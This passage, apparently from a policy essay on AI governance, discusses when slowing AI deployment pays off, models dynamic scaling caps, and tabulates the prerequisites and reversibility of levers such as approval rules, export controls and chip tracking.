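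Waiting is valuable only if people learn something from it. In this example, waiting is better than going to full scale immediately if the chance of learning the answer is above one in six. If the answer emerges only through use, a low cap is better than a ban, because a small trial reveals nearly as much as a large one and does a tenth of the damage. A firm that bore only a quarter of the harm would still go to full scale immediately, because it could expect 11 units from that and only 7 from waiting to learn the answer.

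Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap that changes with new information gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the firm privately knows and however lopsided its incentives. The firm likes risk more than society does, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, it must have a good reason, and society benefits too. The regulator therefore needs no tax or reward below the cap. They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace, which is useful for a government that cannot bind its successors.

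Waiting also gives researchers time to make a bad technology safe, and the model can account for this. But the model assumes only one firm and a regulator who can always enforce the cap. If a rival were going to bring the technology to full scale in the second period regardless, waiting in the example would be worth 1 instead of 7, even if everyone learned the answer. Most of the items on Barnett's list are ways a government could end up in that position.

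In the model, slowing down is not always the best choice. Writing before the summer's incidents, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because scaling up since then had taught people a great deal and caused no significant harm.

### Which levers have to come first

Most levers need something else in place, and governments can build much of it before a crisis.

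| Lever | What it needs first | What people can prepare | What is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rules | Good tests and qualified staff | A law with emergency powers | The rule, since officials get blamed for bad approvals |
| Liability | Evidence of what a model did | Logs and incident reports | The departure of suppliers and insurers |
| Withdrawal of funding | A funder the developer cannot replace | Conditions on subsidies | The breakup of research teams |
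| Norms among researchers | A recognizable line and legal permission to coordinate | Draft limits and an antitrust waiver | Very little |
| Moratoria between states | Chip records and a way to check how chips are used | Trial inspections | Very little, since either side can walk out |
| Export controls | Cooperation from a few suppliers | Mostly in place already | A rival's new chip industry |
| Public stigma | An event people remember | Very little | Fear that outlasts the danger |

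Chip records are the most widely useful preparation, because compute caps, training limits and international inspections all depend on them. Barnett suggests that new chips should work only if their location is verified, and that small buyers should rent computing power instead of owning chips. Renting would make monitoring easier but give more business to the largest cloud companies, which critics of concentrated power would dislike.

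Passing a weak law first could help or hurt. Hashim argued that Anthropic's draft bill might close the policy window and forestall stronger regulation. The drug laws suggest that a weak law can help, since the 1938 law gave the FDA the powers it used to hold back thalidomide and the experience to enforce the strong law of 1962. The outcome probably depends on whether the first law builds an agency and leaves room for stricter rules. The three main bills in Congress would each create a regulator, and none would override stronger state laws.

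A similar choice is whether domestic or international action should come first. In the scenario *AI 2040*, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation, but the AI Futures Project now thinks it may be better to start at home. American companies would learn how to be audited, and China would have less to copy. Lifland would go further and have the United States pause before negotiating. That order saves time, but the United States would give up part of its lead before China had promised anything, so the pause would need an end date or a condition for ending.

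Lifting a rule does not always undo its effects. A government can cancel an export control in a day, but it cannot make China abandon the chip factories built in response. Companies would adapt quickly if an approval law ended, but officials have little reason to end it. Lawmakers could give emergency powers an expiry date, as the draft treaty does with its 30-day changes to thresholds. Approval rules could last longer but require a fresh vote every few years, so supporters would have to show that the danger was still there.
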